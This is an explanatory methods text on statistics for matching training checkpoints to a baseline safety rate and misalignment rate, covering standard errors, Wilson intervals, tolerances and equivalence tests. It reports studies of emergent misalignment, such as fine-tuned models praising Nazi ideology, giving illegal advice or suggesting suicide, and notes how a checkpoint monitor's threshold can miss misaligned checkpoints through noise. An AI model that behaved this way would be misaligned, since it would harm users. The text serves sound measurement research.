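# Matching Training Checkpoints to a Baseline Score, and Setting Tolerances for Safety Rate and Misalignment Rate

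## What it means to match a checkpoint to a baseline score

Matching checkpoints to a baseline score gives language models that were trained differently the same starting point in an experiment. From each training run, the experimenter picks the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) whose measured behaviour, such as the share of safe responses to harmful requests, is closest to a reference value. The next phase of the experiment starts from these checkpoints. The method is useful mainly for studying how quickly a model regains a behaviour that it learned in earlier training and lost in later training.

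A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine how probable each continuation of a text is. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a small, specialised set of examples, and shifts the weights slightly at every step. The effect on behaviour can be large. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security vulnerabilities. On a set of questions unrelated to code, 20% of the new model's answers were misaligned (praise of Nazi ideology, for instance, or plainly illegal advice), compared with 0% of the original model's.

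A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one step of training. In a later experiment on a different model, Betley and colleagues evaluated a checkpoint every 10 steps, which showed how behaviour changed over the whole run. The score rises or falls during training, and matching a checkpoint to a baseline means finding the step at which the score passes the baseline value.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use the method in a three-stage experiment. Stage 1 trains a model towards a behaviour, Stage 2 trains it away again, and Stage 3 repeats the training of Stage 1. In the safety version, Stages 1 and 3 use safe responses to prompts from BeaverTails, a public dataset of harmful requests, and Stage 2 uses unsafe ones. A second version uses harmful or incorrect advice in Stages 1 and 3 and correct advice in Stage 2. They vary the length of Stage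 1 from 128 to 1,024 steps to test whether a longer Stage 1 makes Stage 3 go faster. They do the matching between Stages 2 and 3, taking from each Stage 2 run a checkpoint whose score is back near the baseline score $S_0$, the level from before Stage 1.

### The score

To measure a checkpoint, the experimenter gives it prompts and collects completions, each of which is one response sampled for one prompt. The model produces text piece by piece, assigning a probability to each candidate for the next piece. A setting called temperature determines how the program draws from those probabilities. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable candidate. At temperature 1.0, which Huang and colleagues use throughout, it draws candidates in proportion to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal one time and a set of instructions the next.

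A model's response to the same harmful prompt often varies from one run to the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, the 20 responses did not all get the same label for between 18% and 28% of the prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts with inconsistent labels across seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.0. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers. For that prompt, we can only measure how often the model responds safely, because no single label describes its behavior.

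The labels come from a judge, a model or classifier that reads each completion and assigns it to a category. Larsen used language models as judges, which sorted responses into refusal, partial answer and compliance. Computing a score requires reducing such categories to yes or no, and how they are grouped can change the result considerably. Llama 3.1 8B's responses were 83.1% refusals and 10.9% partial answers, so its safety rate is about 83% if partial answers count as unsafe and 94% if they count as safe.

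Once the judge gives a yes or a no, the score has an exact definition. Write $x$ for a prompt drawn from some population of prompts, $y$ for a completion sampled from the model, and $J(x,y)=1$ for a yes from the judge. Then the score is

$$S = \Pr[J(x,y) = 1],$$

the probability that a random completion to a random prompt gets a yes. Suppose the population held just two prompts, equally common, and the model responded safely to one of them 90% of the time and to the other 30% of the time. The score would be 0.6. Nobody can observe $S$ directly for a real model, since that would take every possible completion to every prompt. Experimenters estimate it from $N$ completions by the mean of the labels:

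$$\hat{S} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x_i, y_i).$$

If 620 of 1,000 completions get a yes, the estimated score is 0.62. Such estimates are right on average, but each is off by some chance amount, which shrinks as the number of completions $N$ grows. The baseline score is also estimated from a sample, so even if the checkpoint and baseline estimates agree to the third decimal, their true scores may be further apart.

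The safety rate is the share of responses to harmful prompts that a judge labels safe. Huang and colleagues compute it on 1,000 randomly chosen BeaverTails prompts, with Google's ShieldGemma-9B as the judge. They ask the judge whether each response violates any of a list of policies on hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexual content and private data. A response counts as safe only if the first word of the judgment is "No", so a response with a garbled judgment counts as unsafe.

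The misalignment rate is the share of responses to a fixed set of 44 probing prompts that a judge labels misaligned. Many of the prompts look innocent, such as one asking for ten ideas for making money quickly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, assembled this evaluation from prompts in earlier work by Betley's group. Their judge grades each answer from 1 to 5 for signs of malicious intent, and grades of 4 and 5 count as misaligned. Huang and colleagues keep the prompts and the cut-off but replace the original judge, GPT-4o, with ShieldGemma-9B. Theirs is strictly a different score, since the judge is part of the definition.

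A high safety rate is good and a high misalignment rate is bad, but in both cases $S$ is the probability of the behaviour that Stages 1 and 3 train. A model that starts Stage 3 with an unusually high misalignment rate is already part of the way to the rate that training on the harmful advice will produce.

### The head start

Suppose model A had a long Stage 1 of safety training and model B had a short one. After Stage 2 has undone most of that training, the experimenter retrains both models on the same safe responses and counts the steps until each reaches a safety rate of 0.90. A takes 60 steps and B takes 90. Some effect of the long safety training seems to have remained in A and sped up relearning.

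But suppose A began the retraining at 0.60 and B at 0.45. Then both gained exactly 0.005 per step, and A finished first because it started closer to the target. If both had begun at 0.45 and A had still finished in 60 steps, a head start could not explain the result, and the experimenter would have to look for a difference between the models that the starting score does not show. The purpose of the match is to rule out a head start. Huang and colleagues give the same reason when they say that the faster Stage 3 should not come from "a higher starting alignment score".

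Subtracting each model's starting score from its later scores is not an adequate substitute for matching. It removes the difference in starting level, but there is good reason to think that the speed of learning also depends on that level, and subtraction does not correct for this. In the equation that Huang and colleagues derive for the change in $S$ after a small training update, one factor is the probability of an acceptable completion multiplied by the probability of an unacceptable one. This factor applies separately at each point in a text, but a single probability illustrates the effect. The product is 0.25 when the probability of an acceptable completion is 0.5, and 0.09 when it is 0.9. With the other factors equal, a model at 0.5 therefore moves almost three times as far as one at 0.9.

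A difference in starting levels can be larger than the effect being measured, as an experiment on factual memory shows. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) taught a small model invented facts, let further training on other material erode them, and then taught them again. For comparison, the model also learned facts whose names and answers it had met in training, but never together. With starting levels subtracted, the model relearned the once-learned facts faster than it learned the comparison facts, by 0.177 on a log-odds scale. But the once-learned facts were already ahead by about 0.4 on the same scale when relearning began, more than twice the effect. The advantage survived when Zhou corrected for this gap with regressions, but Zhou acknowledges that the corrections depend on how far the starting levels of the two groups overlap. Well-matched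 starting levels leave much less to correct, which is why some studies of unlearning, the deliberate removal of knowledge from a model, match behaviour before retraining.

The underlying idea dates to 1885, when the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory*, measured retention by the time a learner saved when relearning the same material. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, write these savings as $(L - L_t)/L$, where $L$ is the time first spent learning the material and $L_t$ is the time spent relearning it. Relearning in half the time gives savings of 0.5.

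Starting Stage 3 from the baseline, the model's score before Stage 1, lets the experimenter compare relearning with first learning, as in Ebbinghaus's comparison, as well as with other runs. A fair comparison between A and B alone would only require matching them to each other, at any score. A common reference is also convenient when there are many runs. Huang and colleagues, for example, match every Stage 1 length separately within each of three random seeds.

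### Other ways to choose a checkpoint

Most people who pick a checkpoint want the best model from a run, so they choose the one that scores best on validation data, meaning examples held back from training. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) examined 75 fine-tuning runs in which the best and worst checkpoints typically differed by 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. Checkpoints chosen by validation loss, a measure of how improbable the model finds the correct answers, were on average 0.76 points worse than the last checkpoint of the run. Choosing by the accuracy of generated answers did better, but in the 60 runs where Chang and colleagues could test this on the full validation set, the average gain over the last checkpoint was 0.01 points, with an uncertainty of about a third of a point either way. Part of the difficulty is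 that a validation set is limited, so a checkpoint may score best because the sample happens to favour it. Matching has the same problem, because when many checkpoints are near the baseline, the one that measures closest may do so by chance.

Taking the last checkpoint requires no measurement and makes runs equal in the amount of training. But the question about A and B requires runs with equal scores. After the same number of Stage 2 steps, a model with a long Stage 1 may have a different score from a model with a short one, which is how the head start arises.

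Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards some answers over others, to push OpenAI's o3-mini towards incorrect advice and insecure code. Later checkpoints were more misaligned but also more incoherent, and no developer would use a model that mostly produces nonsense. So for the runs that learned to earn this reward, they took the last checkpoint under a limit of either 5% incoherence, which covers off-topic and garbled answers, or 15% "loose incoherence", which adds refusals and satirical or absurd answers. The first limit is stricter because off-topic and garbled answers come from overtraining, which better training settings can reduce. Refusals and absurd answers may be side effects of the misalignment being studied, so a tight limit on them might exclude some of its effects.

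A limit of this kind does not constrain the score, so the selected models can have quite different misalignment rates. That suits a study of how misaligned a model can become while still making sense, but it does not equalise starting points. Matching requires a target value, and a checkpoint can miss it by scoring too high or too low.

Still, an experimenter who matches could reasonably borrow the incoherence limit as a second condition, because two broken models can have the same score, and comparing their relearning speeds would not be useful. Zhou found a training recipe that greatly narrowed the gap between once-learned and never-learned facts, to about 0.09. But Zhou rejected it because it reduced the model's answers on both to chance level and ruined its ability to predict ordinary training text.

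### The decisions, in order

The experimenter first chooses the metric and the judge, including the population of prompts, the temperature and the treatment of borderline labels, and keeps them fixed for the baseline and every checkpoint. The experimenter then sets the sample size, which may be limited by the number of prompts available. BeaverTails can supply 1,000 prompts, but the misalignment set has only 44.

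The tolerance is the largest measured gap $|S - S_0|$ at which a checkpoint still counts as matched, and the sample size constrains it. Huang and colleagues set it at 0.005 for the safety rate and 0.03 for the misalignment rate. Whether those values are strict or loose depends on how much each rate varies by chance. A search rule determines which checkpoints to evaluate and which to choose if several qualify. Because the search tends to pick checkpoints whose measured scores are close to the baseline by chance, the chosen checkpoint should be tested again on a confirmation sample of completions that weren't used to select it.

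Stage 3 begins only after this, and so does the comparison that the match was for. The experimenter can compare either the number of steps needed to reach a given score, as in the example of A and B, or the gain after a given number of steps. It is safer to choose the measure before seeing the curves.

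## How much a measured rate varies by chance

In the simplest case, the labels are independent, and the size of the chance error in a measured rate depends on the true rate and the number of completions.

Consider a single label first. It equals 1 with probability $p$, the true rate, and 0 with probability $1-p$. Its variance, which is the average squared distance from $p$, is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

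The variances of independent labels add up, so the number of yeses among $N$ labels has variance $Np(1-p)$. Dividing that number by $N$ gives the rate and divides the variance by $N^2$, which leaves $p(1-p)/N$. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the rate:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

Nobody knows $p$, so in practice the measured rate takes its place. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error beside every evaluation score. For the two sample sizes used by Huang and colleagues, the formula gives these values:

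| True rate | Standard error, 1,000 labels | Standard error, 44 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.033 |
| 0.10 | 0.009 | 0.045 |
| 0.50 | 0.016 | 0.075 |
| 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.045 |

At any given rate, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, $N$, so halving it takes four times as many labels. The error with 44 labels is 4.8 times the error with 1,000.

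The standard error also depends on the rate itself, and is smaller for rates near 0 or 1 than for rates near the middle. A safety rate of 0.50 on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of 0.016. A misalignment rate of 0.05 on 44 prompts has a standard error of 0.033, which is only about twice as large despite the much smaller sample. But 0.033 is two thirds of the misalignment rate. If training raised that rate to 0.50, the standard error would more than double, so measurements on 44 prompts are much more precise for some baselines than for others.

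### Steps of one answer

A rate measured from 44 yes/no labels moves in steps of 1/44, or 0.0227, so it can't be exactly 0.05. The nearest possible values are 0.045 (two misaligned answers) and 0.068 (three). With 1,000 prompts, the steps are 0.001, which is too small to matter.

A model with a true misalignment rate of 0.05 would give no misaligned answers in 10% of evaluations, and so would look perfectly aligned. It would give one misaligned answer in 24% of evaluations, two in 27%, three in 20%, four in 11%, and five or more in 7%. Two evaluations of this model would produce the same rate only about one time in five.

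A difference of one answer can change how a study classifies a checkpoint. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), each checkpoint answers 72 prompts once, so one answer changes the measured rate by about 1.4 percentage points. A checkpoint is classified as dangerous if its misalignment rate is above 6%, which is below the roughly 8% at which misalignment becomes noticeable. If all 72 answers count, a checkpoint needs five misaligned answers to cross the threshold. A checkpoint with a true rate of 8% would give four or fewer about 31% of the time, and so would not be classified as dangerous.

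### Intervals for rates near zero

A method for computing 95% confidence intervals should produce intervals that contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The percentage that actually contain it is the method's coverage. The usual interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured rate $\hat p$, because 95% of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution lies within that distance of its centre.

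This method gives poor intervals when the rate is near zero. If none of 44 answers is misaligned, the estimated standard error is $\sqrt{0 \times 1/44} = 0$ and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, but 44 answers cannot prove that the model never gives a misaligned one. With 2 of 44, the interval runs from −1.6% to 10.7%, although a rate cannot be negative. These errors arise because the method estimates the spread from the same sample as the rate, so a chance error in the rate also distorts the spread. The method also assumes a symmetric distribution, but when the expected count is near zero, the observed count can fall much further above it than below it.

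The Wilson interval avoids the first fault by going through the possible true rates. It keeps each rate $p$ for which the measured rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from $p$ instead of from $\hat p$. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives the two ends, with $z = 1.96$:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2N}}{1+\frac{z^2}{N}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{N}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}+\frac{z^2}{4N^2}}.$$

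For 0 of 44, the upper end of the interval is $z^2/(N+z^2)$, or 8.0%. A model with a true rate of 8% would still produce 44 clean answers in a row about 2.6% of the time.

Two other methods work directly with the probabilities of the counts. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval excludes a rate only if, at that rate, a count at or below the observed one has a probability under 2.5%, or a count at or above it does. The Bayesian (Beta-Bernoulli) method starts by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After $k$ yeses in $N$ labels, the distribution over rates is Beta$(1+k,\,1+N-k)$, and the interval is its middle 95%.

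| Method | 0 of 44 misaligned | 2 of 44 misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% to 0% | −1.6% to 10.7% |
| Wilson | 0% to 8.0% | 1.3% to 15.1% |
| Exact | 0% to 8.0% | 0.6% to 15.5% |
| Beta-Bernoulli | 0.1% to 7.9% | 1.4% to 15.1% |

The last three methods give similar results, and all of them show that 44 labels allow only a rough estimate of the misalignment rate. Two misaligned answers out of 44 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 70 to one in seven.

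Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the methods by simulation. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal interval for large samples.) They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 artificial datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 labels), 80,000 in all. Knowing the true rates, they could count how often each method's intervals contained them, which is the method's coverage. Coverage varied by only about a thousandth across five random seeds.

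At 100 labels, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data many times, also contained the true rate less often than their stated level. The Wilson and Beta-Bernoulli intervals stayed close to their stated levels even in the smaller samples, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either.

A uniform spread of true rates is a poor model of misalignment, where most rates of interest are low. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also fixed the true rate at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, with 3,000 datasets for each, and got similar results. By symmetry, the results for 0.95 also apply to 0.05. For 44 labels and a true rate of 0.05, an exact calculation shows that the normal interval contains the true rate 89% of the time and the Wilson interval 98%. Nearly all of the normal interval's misses occur in samples with no misaligned answers.

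More labels do not always improve coverage. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that for a true rate of 0.005, the coverage of the 95% normal interval is 94.5% with 591 labels and 79.2% with 592. Coverage drops because samples with exactly one yes, about 15% of the total, give an interval that ends just above 0.005 with 591 labels but just below it with 592. Even at a true rate of 0.5, coverage moves erratically, from 91.9% with 40 labels to 95.1% with 44.

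The alternatives also have weaknesses. Brown and colleagues call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" because it is usually wider than it needs to be. The Wilson interval's coverage drops sharply at a few true rates very close to zero. For example, one misaligned answer in 44 gives a Wilson interval that begins at 0.40%. If the true rate is just under that, the interval from any sample of 44 with a misaligned answer misses it, and coverage falls to about 84%. An experimenter whose base model is almost never misaligned may want to check the exact interval as well.

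Miller recommends the normal interval for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept it for benchmarks with thousands of examples but decline to name a sample size at which it becomes safe. The choice of interval makes a large difference for a misalignment rate on 44 prompts but almost none for a safety rate around 0.50 on 1,000 prompts, where both methods give a margin of about three percentage points either way.

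### The error in the baseline

A match compares two measured rates, and both contain errors. If the experimenter evaluates the checkpoint and the baseline on separate samples of prompts, the errors are independent and their variances add:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_S^2 + \mathrm{SE}_0^2}.$$

When the checkpoint and baseline have equal rates and sample sizes, the gap between their rates has a standard error $\sqrt 2$ times that of either rate. This standard error is 0.022 for a safety rate of 0.50 on 1,000 prompts and 0.046 for a misalignment rate of 0.05 on 44. Any tolerance has to be judged against these larger figures, because treating the baseline as a known constant would understate the error by almost a third.

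The baseline's error also differs from the checkpoints' errors because every run shares it. Suppose a base model's true safety rate is 0.50, but the one baseline evaluation gives 0.52. The experimenter searches every Stage 2 run for a checkpoint near 0.52. The chosen checkpoints have their own errors, some up and some down, but on average they start Stage 3 with a true safety rate about 0.02 too high.

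Runs with a long Stage 1 and runs with a short one start Stage 3 too high by the same amount on average, so comparing them remains reasonably fair. Comparing Stage 3 with Stage 1 is less fair, because Stage 1 started from 0.50 and every Stage 3 run starts slightly higher, which would look like faster relearning.

Matching more runs to the same baseline reading does not remove the shift. If four runs each have a checkpoint that matches the baseline exactly on 1,000 prompts, the difference between their average starting level and the baseline's true level has a standard error of about 0.018. With a fresh baseline evaluation for each run, it would be 0.011. Extra baseline completions are therefore worthwhile, since they improve every match at once.

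### Prompts and completions

The labels vary for two reasons: another sample would contain other prompts, and the model could have answered the same prompts differently. Miller separates the two. Let $x_i$ be the probability that a completion to prompt $i$ gets a yes. With one completion per prompt, the variance of a label splits into

$$p(1-p) = \mathrm{Var}(x_i) + \mathrm{E}[x_i(1-x_i)].$$

The first term measures how much the prompts differ. The second is the average variance of the completions to a single prompt. In the earlier example of two equally common prompts, with safe response rates of 90% and 30%, the first term is 0.09 and the second is 0.15. They add up to 0.24, or $0.6 \times 0.4$, matching the formula for the overall rate. Three eighths of the variance comes from the choice of prompts.

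Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the second term, and gives an example in which the $x_i$ of true/false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, the prompts contribute 1/12 and the completions 1/6. At temperature 0, every question has a fixed answer, so the completions contribute nothing, but the prompts contribute 1/4. The total is the same, but repeated sampling can no longer reduce any of it. Changing the temperature can also shift the score itself, so the experimenter would be matching a different behaviour.

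The split matters most for the misalignment rate, because its prompts differ so much. The 44 prompts cover eight topics, from health (ten prompts) and unethical advice (seven) to open-ended messages such as "hey I feel bored" (two). Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, before any fine-tuning on bad advice. Its misalignment rate was 7%, mostly because of a few narrow failings such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and it was not misaligned across the whole set.

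A misalignment rate of 3 in 44, or about 7%, can vary by different amounts when the evaluation is repeated on the same prompts, depending on how the risk is spread across them. If every prompt has the same 6.8% chance of a misaligned answer, the standard error is 0.038, as in the simple formula. If six prompts go wrong half the time and the other 38 never do, the expected rate is the same but the standard error is 0.028. If three prompts always go wrong and the rest never do, every repetition gives exactly 3 in 44. In all three cases, the standard error would be 0.038 if each repetition used a new set of 44 prompts drawn at random from the same population.

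The right standard error depends on whether the models must match on these 44 prompts or on the wider population the prompts represent. Huang and colleagues define their score over a distribution of prompts, which suggests the population. They also note that the sampling error can be made as small as the evaluation budget allows. That holds for BeaverTails, from which the experimenter could draw more prompts, but not for the misalignment set, which has only these 44. Generating more completions would reduce only the part of the error that comes from completions. Because the prompts were not drawn at random, treating them as a sample from a wider population is an assumption.

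A narrow claim doesn't need that assumption. If the experimenter tracks Stage 3 on the same 44 prompts, a match on those prompts is enough to rule out a head start in that curve. But suppose one model has become unreliable on six health prompts and another on six prompts about unethical advice. Both may have a misalignment rate of 3 in 44. The first model would have a higher rate on a set with more health questions, so the claim that the two started out equally misaligned would hold only for this mix of topics.

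### The same prompts for both models

Giving the baseline model and the checkpoint the same prompts reduces the error in the gap. If the sample happens to contain many difficult prompts, both rates shift together and the difference between them changes little. Miller gives the standard error for such paired evaluations as

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_S^2 + \mathrm{SE}_0^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_S\,\mathrm{SE}_0},$$

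where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' labels across the prompts. With yes/no labels there is an easier way to calculate it. Count the prompts on which only the checkpoint gets a yes, $b$, and those on which only the baseline model does, $c$. The gap is $(b-c)/N$, and when $b$ and $c$ are nearly equal, its standard error is close to $\sqrt{b+c}/N$. If two models both score 0.50 on 1,000 prompts and their labels differ on 250 of them, the standard error is 0.016, compared with 0.022 for separate prompts.

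Pairing cancels only the variance that comes from prompts. In the two-prompt example, a model compared with itself would get different labels on about 300 of 1,000 prompts because it answers differently each time. The standard error of the gap would be 0.017, compared with 0.022 without pairing. The benefit shrinks further if training has changed which prompts a model handles badly, as with the health and unethical-advice models.

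With 44 prompts, the paired formula fails for rates near zero, just as the normal interval does. If both models give misaligned answers to the same two prompts and no others, $b$ and $c$ are both zero, so the standard error is zero too. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated paired comparisons and found that every non-Bayesian method they tried had coverage well below its stated level in small samples. They recommend a Bayesian model of the pairs. A simpler substitute, which ignores the pairing, is to draw many values from each model's Beta distribution and subtract one model's values from the other's. For two models with 2 misaligned answers each, the resulting 95% interval extends about ten percentage points on either side of zero.

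### Variants of one question

All the formulas for unpaired rates so far count each prompt as separate evidence, which is wrong when several prompts are versions of one question. The core questions of the emergent-misalignment evaluation by Betley's group are an example. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists eight of them, including a request for ways to make a quick buck. The evaluation file described in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) has 24 prompts, which include open-ended prompts, variants that involve JSON, and variants built on a code template. The 24 therefore appear to be the eight questions in three formats each.

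A model that suggests fraud in reply to one version of a prompt may well do so in reply to the others. If all three versions always get the same label, the 24 prompts carry only as much information as eight, and the true standard error is $\sqrt 3$, or about 1.7, times what the simple formula gives. For groups of $m$ prompts whose labels have correlation $r$ within a group, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)r}$. For three versions with a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 1.4.

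Miller measures this effect from the data with a clustered standard error. To calculate it, subtract the overall rate from every label and add up the results within each group $g$ to get a group total $D_g$. Then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_g D_g^2}.$$

If every group holds a single prompt, this equals the simple formula. If labels in a group tend to be high or low together, the differences add up instead of cancelling, and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error for Anthropic's models was 3.05 times the simple one. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has the same math problems in several languages, and only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test.

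The 72-prompt evaluation with the 6% threshold includes the 24 core questions, which are eight questions in three versions each. Its noise estimate of 1.4% was calculated as if all 72 prompts were independent. If the three versions of each question always received the same label and the other 48 prompts were independent, the standard error would be about 29% larger than that calculation gives.

The clustered formula is unreliable when there are few groups. Bowyer and colleagues simulated groups of questions that differed in difficulty and found that the formula did not achieve correct coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model with a separate rate for each group did so at every sample size.

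Whether topics count as groups is harder to decide. The four prompts about vulnerable users are different questions, but a model with a specific failing may get all four wrong. If another version of the evaluation could have covered other topics, the eight topics count as eight groups, and the simple standard error is too small. If every version would cover the same topics in the same proportions, differences between topics are a fixed part of the score and add no chance error.

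## How to set the tolerance for each metric

Two quantities matter when choosing a tolerance, and a figure such as 0.03 could refer to either. The equivalence margin is the largest true gap between two models that would not affect the conclusion. The chance gap is the measured difference that sampling alone produces between two models with the same true rate. The margin depends on the purpose of the experiment. If a true difference of 0.03 in the misalignment rate would distort the Stage 3 comparison, it would do so with 44 prompts or 44,000. The chance gap depends only on the rates and the number of prompts.

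Huang and colleagues use the chance gap to explain their larger tolerance for the misalignment rate, citing the variance of an evaluation with only 44 prompts. This doesn't establish whether 0.03 is proportionate to that variance, or whether a match within 0.03 is close enough for the experiment.

### Tolerances in proportion to the noise

Suppose that a checkpoint and the base model have exactly the same true rate. If the experimenter sets the tolerance $\tau$ at $k$ standard errors of the gap, the checkpoint passes a single check with probability

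$$\Pr(|\hat S - \hat S_0| < k\,\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gap}}) \approx 2\Phi(k) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 38% for $k = 0.5$, 68% for $k = 1$ and 95% for $k = 1.96$. The same $k$ therefore makes two metrics equally hard for a truly matched checkpoint to pass, and the noise-scaled rule follows: set the tolerances in proportion to the standard errors. Write $p_m$ for the baseline misalignment rate and $p_s$ for the baseline safety rate. With 44 and 1,000 completions per model, the ratio of the tolerances should be

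$$\frac{\tau_m}{\tau_s} = \sqrt{\frac{1000}{44}} \times \sqrt{\frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{p_s(1-p_s)}}.$$

The first factor is 4.8. When the two rates are equal, the second factor is 1, so a tolerance of 0.005 for the safety rate corresponds to 4.8 × 0.005 = 0.024 for the misalignment rate. Huang and colleagues use 0.03, which is 6 times the safety rate tolerance.

The two baselines are unlikely to be equal, however, and the second factor can change the answer a good deal:

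| Baseline safety rate | Baseline misalignment rate | Ratio of tolerances | Counterpart of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 2.1 | 0.010 |
| 90% | 5% | 3.5 | 0.017 |
| 90% | 10% | 4.8 | 0.024 |
| 90% | 17% | 6.0 | 0.030 |
| 90% | 50% | 7.9 | 0.040 |

A ratio of 6 is in proportion to the noise if, for example, the base model is safe 90% of the time and misaligned 17% of the time. If the safety rate is between about 20% and 80%, no misalignment rate gives a ratio that high.

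### What 0.005 and 0.03 accept

Much of this precision disappears with 44 single answers because the gap moves in steps of 0.0227. Any tolerance above 0.0227 and up to 0.0455 accepts a difference of at most one answer, so 0.024 and 0.03 are equivalent. The table's 0.010 and 0.017 are also equivalent to each other, since both allow only identical counts. For the safety rate, a gap below 0.005 means a difference of at most four responses in 1,000.

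Huang and colleagues call both tolerances strict, and they are strict compared with the noise. The safety tolerance is 0.22 standard errors of the gap at a baseline of 50% and 0.37 at a baseline of 90%. The misalignment tolerance is 0.65 standard errors at a baseline of 5%. A checkpoint whose true rate equals the baseline therefore often fails. It passes a single check 16% of the time at a safety rate of 50%, 26% at a safety rate of 90%, and 55% at a misalignment rate of 5%.

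These choices are defensible. If the aim is to treat the metrics alike, the misalignment tolerance should be larger, and a factor of 6 is close to the 4.8 implied by the sample sizes. With 44 answers, the only stricter rule is to require equal counts. If the baseline and a checkpoint both had a true rate of 5%, the checkpoint would meet that rule only one time in five, so allowing a difference of one answer is reasonable for a search.

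A larger tolerance allows for noise in the measured rates but doesn't reduce it, so a pass is weak evidence that the true rates are equal. With a baseline of 5%, a checkpoint with a true misalignment rate of 10% passes 33% of the time, more than half as often as a checkpoint whose true rate is 5%. A checkpoint with a true rate of 15% passes 13% of the time.

The safety tolerance looks stricter but has much the same weakness. It limits the measured gap to half a percentage point, but the standard error of that gap is still 2.2 points. Against a baseline of 50%, a checkpoint with a true safety rate of 52% passes 11% of the time, compared with 16% for a perfect match.

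We can work out how much accuracy a strict tolerance buys. Suppose that, before the measurement, true gaps over a wide range around zero are about equally plausible. For a given measured gap, the true gap then lies around it with a spread of $\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gap}}$. If the measured gaps of accepted checkpoints are spread evenly between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, their true gaps have a spread of

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gap}}^2 + \tau^2/3}.$$

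For a safety rate of 50% on 1,000 prompts, tightening the tolerance from 0.02 to 0.005 reduces the standard deviation of the true difference between an accepted checkpoint and the baseline by only a tenth, from 0.0252 to 0.0225. It also lowers the chance of accepting a checkpoint whose true rate equals the baseline's from 62% to 16%. Below about half a standard error, a stricter tolerance mostly rejects good checkpoints. More completions would reduce the sampling error, which accounts for most of the spread.

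### Testing for equivalence

In an ordinary significance test, the experimenter assumes that two rates are equal and looks for evidence against that. To show that the rates match closely enough, the experimenter has to assume instead that they differ by at least the margin, and find evidence against that.

Drug regulators faced this problem when they had to decide whether two formulations of a drug have the same average bioavailability, the extent to which the drug reaches the bloodstream. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) examines two solutions. The Power Approach, in the usual form described in the abstract, tests for no difference at the 0.05 level and requires an estimated power (the probability of detecting a difference of a given size) of 0.80. The alternative uses two one-sided tests and is now usually called TOST.

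For a margin $m$, one test tries to reject the hypothesis that the true gap is $m$ or more, and the other that it is $-m$ or less. Each uses the 0.05 level, and the experimenter declares equivalence only if both reject. That happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between $-m$ and $m$. A 90% interval is enough because it leaves 5% on each side, and the true gap cannot lie beyond both ends at once. With the normal approximation, the condition is

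$$|\hat S - \hat S_0| < m - 1.645\,\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gap}}.$$

For a fixed margin, the right-hand side is a tolerance that shrinks as the evaluation gets noisier, whereas the noise-scaled tolerance grows. It shrinks because, with more noise, the measured gap can understate the true gap by more. When $1.645\,\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gap}}$ exceeds the margin, even a measured gap of zero fails.

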